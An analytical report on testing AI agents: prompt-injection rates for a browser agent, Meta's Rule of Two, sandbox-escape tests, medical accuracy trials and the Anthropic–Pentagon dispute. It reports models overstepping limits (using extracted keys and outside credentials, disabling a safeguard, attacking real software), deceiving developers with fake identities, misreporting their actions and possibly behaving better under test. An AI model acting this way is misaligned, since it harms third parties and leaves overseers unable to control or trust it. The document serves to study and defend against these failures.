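For the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The tests used an "autonomous mode" in which Claude asks for approval much less often. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people cannot see, the new defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

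Anthropic considered this too risky for general release, though it did not say what rate would be low enough. It opened the pilot to 1,000 subscribers and asked for people whose set-ups were not safety-critical. It also blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content, and by default had it ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such an agent should be released without completely reliable protection. His criticism is fair for autonomous mode, which Anthropic did not recommend. The limits on sites and purchases reduced the harm from the remaining failures, but a user could still lose an inbox.

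Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, reports much lower rates for newer models with two added safeguards. Probes scan web content for likely attacks and warn Claude about them. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for and blocks any that do not match.

| Test | Model | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
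| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude at the time | None | 23.6% |
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude at the time | New defences | 11.2% |
| Current test | Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Current test | Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Current test | Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Current test | Fable 5 | Probes and classifier | 0.3% |
| Current test | Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 | Probes and classifier | 0% |

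The current test is harder than the pilot's. No attack in the older test succeeded against Opus 5, even without the added safeguards, so Anthropic retired that test and had professional red-teamers supply stronger attacks. The same model then failed 3.8% of the time. Someone who saw only the older result might have concluded that Opus 5 needed no further protection. The newer attacks also succeeded almost as often against the best safeguards of November 2025 as without them.

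With these results, Anthropic opened the extension to all paying customers and let Claude act without approval for each step. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, automatic approval is now the default in the extension's main side panel. Financial sites are no longer blocked, but Claude has to ask before it opens one. Claude is still not allowed to visit adult sites or sites with pirated content, or to trade stocks.

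Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or process health information. Online banking with Claude has therefore gone from a prohibited use to an unsupported one. The guidance is less clear about entering sensitive data, listing it both as an action that needs confirmation and as one that Claude may not do at all.

The evidence is good enough to let an agent fill in forms on an ordinary supplier's website, but it is weaker for letting one use a bank account. Anthropic reports that all the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios, but it does not say how many attacks it tried, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the success rate in more severe ones. A low rate can also mean many victims if there are many attacks. If Fable 5's users met a million attacks a year as strong as the ones in the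 test, a 0.3% success rate would mean 3,000 successful attacks, compared with 112,000 at the pilot's 11.2%.

An injection test also covers only attacks that get the model to follow planted instructions. Even if the model ignores all of them, flaws in the software around it can leave users exposed. TechRadar reports that the security firm Koi Security found such a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, which trusted every web address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses had a bug that let attackers run their own code, so just visiting a malicious page could put a user at risk.

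In July 2025, government testers at CAISI found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's browsing agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but when it combined them with a prompt injection, the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. Neither tests of the model alone nor a conventional security review that left out the model would have found the attack.

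### Two rules for choosing an agent's tasks

In the NCSC's advice, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider can trick into misusing them. A deployer should therefore first ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. It should restrict those tools with ordinary software, whose rules a prompt cannot override, and keep records that would reveal failed attacks. If the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

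Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy material;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act unless a person approves its actions or the deployer has "another reliable means of validation". The reasoning is that the worst attacks need a way in, something worth stealing or damaging, and a way to act on it, so removing any one of these stops them.

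Applied to an email assistant, the two rules give these results:

| Version of the assistant | Reads strangers' mail | Sees private data | Acts without approval | Worst an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies for the owner to send | Yes | Yes | No | Plant a misleading summary or draft |
| Sends replies itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Have it forward the owner's private mail |
| Sends replies and pays bills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Take the money too |
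| Sends replies, reads only trusted senders | No | Yes | Yes | Forward private mail, after taking over a trusted sender's account |
| Sends replies from an empty test mailbox | Yes | No | Yes | Send spam |

Meta's rule excludes the second and third versions unless someone approves what they send or pay. The rule does not depend on how much is at stake, so it applies equally to both, although the third can do far more damage. The NCSC's question does distinguish them, since a small business might accept a slight chance that a stranger will read its correspondence and still refuse to risk its bank balance.

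The drafting assistant satisfies the rule of two but is not safe for every user. A planted instruction could make it report that a supplier has new bank details, and the owner might then pay the attacker by hand. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. Under the NCSC's advice, a law firm that moves clients' money might decide against even this version, or require staff to phone suppliers before changing any payment details. The assistant must also not load web addresses it has written itself, because an address can contain private data and opening it sends that data out.

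David C also reports a stricter idea from an exchange between Willison and another programmer, that a model reading someone's text should be limited to that person's privileges. A stranger has no right to search the owner's inbox or send mail from the owner's account, so the assistant should not be able to do either while it reads the stranger's email. Taken literally, this rules out the drafting assistant too if it searches old emails to write its replies. Few people would want an assistant this restricted, but a company could use one to sort incoming mail from unknown senders.

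An agent can sometimes have all three properties one after another instead of all at once. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The email assistant could look up a sender's company this way before reading the inbox. It might still pick up a planted instruction on the web, but it would have no way to send anything out.

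Claude in Chrome reads strangers' web pages, uses the owner's logins and by default acts without approval, so it has all three properties. Whether it breaks Meta's rule depends on whether Anthropic's classifier counts as a reliable means of validation. Meta wrote the rule for the period before anyone could reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Someone could argue from the 2026 results that this period is ending, but the rates of zero and 0.3% come from attacks that the testers already had, and the previous year's safeguards did not hold up well over time. It would be sensible to accept the classifier where a mistake is easy to undo and to keep human approval for payments.

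Requiring user approval can also fail. Meta warns that users may confirm actions blindly, and Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees the same problem, because people pay less attention when an agent asks constantly. A user who has already approved 50 harmless actions in a day will probably not read the 51st request carefully. Requiring approval only for payments and messages to new recipients therefore protects the user better than requiring it for every action.

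### Overreach and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. It might find the owner's password in a file and use it because the task would otherwise fail. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done.

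GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing demanding tasks without help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and having it persist when it meets obstacles. The trade-off is plausible because an agent that never gives up will eventually try something its user did not authorise.

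Overstepping is also worse when the agent reports that everything went as planned, because the user may not know to change the password or restore the files until the damage has spread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar combination of faults in earlier models. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

The decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra affected users little, since they still had GPT-6 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford University also welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI said that the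 model "didn't quite meet the bar" but did not publish the threshold or the scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than its predecessor, or how OpenAI would treat the next borderline case.

### Why two tests of GPT-6 Astra disagree

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that stayed on sale, partly because it overreached less than GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest test used 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI removed the last step of each conversation and had both models redo it, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the results for severity. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.

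Astra received 34 flags at that level or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so it is unlikely to be chance. The flagged cases look like overeagerness. Asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, it changed a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

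Astra's rate is 0.063%, or about one task in 1,600. A company that gave it 20,000 such tasks a day could still expect 12 or 13 severe flags daily.

AISI published the opposite finding on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reporting more frequent unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than with earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. This all happened in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off.

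| | OpenAI's Codex test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary engineering work | Very hard hacking challenges, after earlier attempts had failed |
| Part the model carried out | The last step of a conversation | A simulated attempt at the challenge |
| What counted | Any severe overreach | A completed attack on outside software |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% | 6.3% |

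Both results can be right, because engineers who want a bug fixed rarely put an agent in a position where attacking a stranger's software would help. AISI designed its challenges to put agents in that position, with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol, so it may finish more of the attacks it starts. Greater skill probably explains only part of the difference, because AISI found that Astra carried out more unsanctioned activity in general.

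Temptation alone does not explain the disagreement either. OpenAI's test with planted targets also used extremely hard hacking tasks, and Astra never went after the targets. The forbidden target in that test was part of the test's own machinery, whereas in AISI's simulation it was other people's software on the internet. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, so Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning a general rule about other people's property. Barez similarly argues of GPT-6.1 Astra that better scores on the tests where a problem appeared do not show that the cause is fixed.

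At launch, OpenAI drew a broader conclusion from the planted-target test, citing it as one reason customers could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment." Six days later, it expanded the limitations in the system card, which now correctly states that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

In the early results that AISI shared with OpenAI, the wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra overstepped. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. AISI later published a higher rate, 29.2%, presumably because it used different runs or counted differently. Anyone who assigns work to an agent can take the same precaution at no cost by listing in the instructions which systems it may access.

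According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated message left the decision to Astra. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the message probably did not come from a person. Deployers should therefore make sure that an unattended agent gets a clear refusal or no answer when it asks to do something risky.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have attacked because it noticed signs of a simulation, in which case the test overstates the danger to real systems. But a model can also be wrong about what is simulated. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test with open internet access in July 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real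 software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, though the attack failed. AISI found that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic replayed the episode from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 attacked again in 83% of runs, while three other models attacked in 0% to 13%.

OpenAI's simulation may instead understate misbehaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the Codex tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned it, the drop in severe flags was still about 57%. This check is useful, but it misses suspicions that a model does not write down. The outside evaluator Apollo Research saw such remarks in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that Astra's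 low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence either way.

A software company choosing a coding agent can reasonably rely on the Codex test and prefer Astra to Sol. A security team with access to Astra's hacking abilities should pay more attention to AISI's test, which is closer to the team's own work, and should cut the agent off from any network the exercise does not need.

OpenAI also tested Astra on browser and office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without a written policy on when to ask the user, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%, so Sol, the older model, did almost as well with the policy as Astra did without it. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Still, an agent that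 makes unauthorised payments in 4.3% of difficult cases should have a spending limit built into the payment software, so that the limit holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

### Sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tests overreach by deliberately weakening a sandbox and checking whether the model goes outside it. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%.

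Siren, a later test that Anthropic published on November 24, used routine tasks. Exame reports that Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. The rates are lower than in the first test, as expected when a model has less reason to escape, and the three Mythos models rank in the same order. This agreement is evidence that the newer models respect such limits more, at least in Anthropic's tests. Stating the rules of the environment again reduced attempts to go beyond it.

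Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models behaving better when they suspect a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes them harder to predict in real use, but it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low and released them. thezvi tentatively agreed with that rating.

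A deployer can limit what an agent is able to do without settling how genuine the improvement is. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents warns that a model's behaviour is not a security control and tells customers to restrict network access to the destinations the agent needs. This restriction still leaves a gap, because permission to connect to a destination covers everything the agent can do there. An agent allowed to download code from GitHub might also be able to post code there, as Mythos 5 did in July.

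### What governments and buyers do with the results

Governments have used hijacking tests to compare models from different countries. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In its simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. This is a strong reason to prefer another model for an agent that reads strangers' email, but a ratio does not show whether either model is safe enough. If the lower rate were 0.1%, the higher would be 1.2%, which could be acceptable for a news summariser, but a lower rate of 5% would put the higher at 60%.

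The best-known bans on DeepSeek came months before CAISI's evaluation. Australia, Taiwan and several US states barred it from government devices early in 2025, mainly because of concerns about data and national security. Those concerns are about who receives the information that users type in, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have removed them.

Organisations that buy an agent can usually set their own limits. Anthropic lets companies restrict its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, to approved sites, and recommends a short list for those with sensitive data. The extension is off by default for customers that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If an administrator turns it on, it cannot open any site until the administrator allows specific sites or changes the default. Even then, Anthropic's contract for handling patient data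 does not cover the extension, so a hospital could let Claude order office supplies on one approved website but would lack the contract's protection if it let the agent open patient records.

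## Accuracy tests and trials with users in high-stakes work

Before a hospital lets a model read patient records, it also has to find out how often the model makes medical errors. The concern here is that a model may not be accurate or dependable enough for the job, rather than so capable that it is too dangerous to offer openly. The evidence comes from exam-style tests, expert checks for mistakes and, less often, trials with the people who would use the system.

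### From GPT-4V to the health products of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) records an early decision of this kind. Medically trained red-teamers tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, on scans and on medical questions that a patient or doctor might ask. The model sometimes answered a question correctly and then got the same question wrong. It also mixed up left and right. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body, and a model that misses this can report a tumour in the healthy lung. OpenAI therefore did not consider this version "fit for performing any medical function".

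The card gives no error rate for these mistakes, but OpenAI did not need one, because a handful of serious errors is enough reason not to support a use. Approving the use would have required far more evidence, because OpenAI would have had to show that such errors are rare. By the rule of three, showing that the model errs on fewer than one in 1,000 scans takes about 3,000 scans without a mistake.

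The statement made medical use unsupported but did not stop it. OpenAI had sampled requests from more than a thousand early testers and found that they were already asking about diagnoses, treatments and how to take their medicines.

Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people and people with low vision, set narrower limits on the same model. Its assistant describes users' phone photos. Nearly 200 people tried it from March to early August 2023, and by September 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. Some testers reported that the assistant made errors with great confidence, including naming a dish that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes kept the product but warned users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Users could also switch to a human volunteer. Reading a menu and reading a pill bottle require similar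 abilities, but a mistake about the pills could be fatal. The warning has a weakness, because someone who cannot see the label cannot easily notice a wrong answer.

Models have improved so much since then that GPT-4V's errors are no guide to what current models can do. By 2026 Microsoft was offering Copilot Health, and Anthropic had adjusted Fable 5's classifiers to let the model help doctors with clinical questions. The limits on use now depend more on the setting. For example, Anthropic still advises against processing health information with its browser agent, presumably because of prompt injection rather than gaps in the model's medical knowledge.

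### What happened when people used the models

GPT-4V also matched physicians' accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions, but it gave flawed reasons for its answers (Jin, Chen and Zhou, 2024, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*). A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers and usually includes the relevant facts, so a model may pick the right answer even if it has misread the image. A patient with a rash doesn't provide a list of possible answers and may not know which facts are relevant. The exam score may accurately measure medical knowledge, but it is not a valid measure of how well the model would help that patient.

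Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the gap directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as one about a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case.

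The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once per case and as often as they liked. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person handled up to two cases, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice, until every group had produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

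| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the best course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

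The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 33% of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 46% of the control group would have done so. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 6 percentage points, so a small benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

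Most of the models' knowledge was lost at two points, the first of which was the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. Only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole case.

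The second was the participant's choice among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The average number of correct conditions fell from about 0.75 in the conversation to about 0.51 in the final answer, a drop of nearly a third.

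The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model told someone in Britain to call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

A model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix either of the two main problems. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a model that asked good questions might fix much of the first problem. The second problem needs clearer advice, with the most dangerous possibility first and a plain statement of what to do about it.

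Exam questions and simulated patients would have missed these problems. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that matched the conditions in their cases. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, considerably better than real people. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores only weakly predicted which cases real people would find hard. A deployer that tests a health assistant on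 simulated patients to save time and money may therefore overestimate how well it works and look for problems in the wrong cases.

The trial has its own limits. Participants only read about an illness, and real patients might try harder or panic. Participants also earned only £2.25 each, but the control group earned the same, so low pay cannot easily explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions. A more serious limit is the age of the models, which the researchers tested between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would benefit.

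Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care. That is reasonable, because nobody had shown that the models helped. But the result is a weak argument for blocking health questions altogether. People who cannot ask a chatbot will mostly search the internet, and participants who did so chose the right course of action about as often as those who used a chatbot. The trial mainly shows that a company advertising a health assistant needs evidence from people who have used it. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each costs about £3,000, so a large developer could easily repeat the trial for every major model.

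Even a trial with real users is evidence mainly about the setting where it took place. Two randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had opposite results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, although stronger students gained the most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The trials differed in the tutor, the age of the students and the measure of success, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered, though the teacher's role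 is an obvious candidate. A school should not count the Sierra Leone result as evidence for leaving students alone with a tutor.

### Whether human review catches the errors

Developers often allow high-risk advice only if a qualified person checks it. Anthropic's usage policy requires this check in areas such as law and finance, and for advice on a particular patient's dose. It also requires deployers to tell the people they advise that AI helped produce the advice.

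OpenAI's 2025 policy forbade tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. That could arguably include a doctor who helped design the service but never sees the individual answers. Anthropic's wording is stricter about timing, since the professional has to see the advice before it goes out. OpenAI's separate rule on human review of high-stakes decisions now refers to actions, which suits agents better than Anthropic's wording because an agent can cancel a patient's appointment without giving anyone advice.

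Both companies assume that the reviewer will notice when the model is wrong. Bean and colleagues cite studies that cast doubt on this. In one, radiologists with help from an AI system read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the system alone. In another, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did best. These experiments tested whether AI helps doctors, which is slightly different from whether doctors catch its errors. But if the doctors had corrected the AI's mistakes and kept its correct answers, they would have done better than the AI alone.

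A short calculation shows how review can make results worse. Let *e* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Then:

*error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w*

Suppose that the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The error rate after review is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 7.3%, compared with 5% for the model alone. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer changes fewer than about 2.6% of the correct answers to wrong ones. That limit falls to about 0.5% if the model is wrong in only 1% of cases, so a reviewer has to be more careful about overruling a more accurate model.

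The formula counts all errors equally, so it undervalues reviewers' work. The good a pharmacist does by stopping one fatal dose outweighs the harm of a few needless brand changes. A deployer should therefore estimate the rates separately for the errors that matter most.

Explanations may not help the reviewer much either. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer if the model gives convincing reasons for it, and a careful reviewer may overrule a right answer if the model gives poor reasons for it, as GPT-4V did. A clinic that uses a model to save its doctors' time will also be tempted to give them only 30 seconds for each case, which is too short to check a diagnosis properly.

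Telling people that they are using AI helps catch even fewer errors. Everyone who used the chatbot in the trial knew it was a chatbot, and one user justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Disclosure respects people's right to know and lets them ask for a second opinion, but it does not equip them to judge the advice.

Deployers can measure how well review works by slipping known errors into the reviewer's ordinary queue. If a doctor catches all of 60 planted dosing errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share missed, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. The deployer should also count how often the doctor changes correct answers. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rule requires such a test, so a clinic can comply with either even if its reviewer approves everything.

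### Anthropic, the Pentagon and autonomous weapons

Human approval is also at issue in the best-known dispute over a developer's limits on use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed much that the public version did not, including offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which it kept throughout.

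Anthropic's chief executive defended them on different grounds, which for weapons were mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons vital and thought that even fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no person involved, might prove critical for national defence. But Amodei argued that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

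Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values even where it is currently legal. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Improving the model's accuracy would not resolve this objection, because it would make the surveillance more effective.

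The two kinds of argument overlap somewhat. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. And it told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values, an argument that applies to weapons as well. Still, the distinction matters because an argument from reliability should no longer apply once the evidence of reliability is good enough.

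Anthropic has good reason to doubt that Claude is ready to choose targets. An enemy will disguise vehicles and try to deceive the system, so a low error rate on a test range would not hold up, just as low error rates in prompt injection tests do not hold up against attackers who adapt. But Amodei cites no test results in his statement and names no acceptable error rate, so the Pentagon could not know what would persuade Anthropic to lift the restriction. The argument also applies, less strongly, to some weapons that Amodei accepts, because human approval may catch few of the system's mistakes if an operator has only seconds to approve each target.

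The Pentagon's main reply concerns who should decide. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a company's executives, answer for those decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael added a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That would be unworkable in the middle of an attack. Michael also wrote that a supplier could change how a model behaves, leaving the military dependent on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.

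Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic prohibits both uses, so the immediate disagreement was about whether a supplier may write such limits into a contract. The Pentagon's intentions could change under the next secretary, however, and a contract that allows every lawful use would still be in force.

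The government's case is strongest where a supplier claims to have a better standard than the law for what the military should do. It is weaker on reliability, because the developer knows things about a model's failures that the buyer does not. But the buyer knows more about the weapon and the battlefield, and can run tests that the developer cannot. As a compromise, Anthropic could have documented autonomous weapons as an unsupported use and left the Pentagon to test the model and accept the remaining risk. Anthropic went further and prohibited the use. It can fairly point out that soldiers and civilians would bear much of that risk without having agreed to it. But the same is true of many weapons, and governments usually decide whether to use those.

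The veto was also weaker than Hegseth suggested. The California court found that the limits on Claude's military version were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. An updated model would be a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. Such tests should catch many unwanted refusals, but only in the situations they cover.

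On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated it a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
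|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
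| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence weak. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, as Anthropic had acknowledged all along, but it could not punish Anthropic for criticising the government.

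The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI during an active military conflict. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas held in September that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the law's sense, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

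In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the statute do. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

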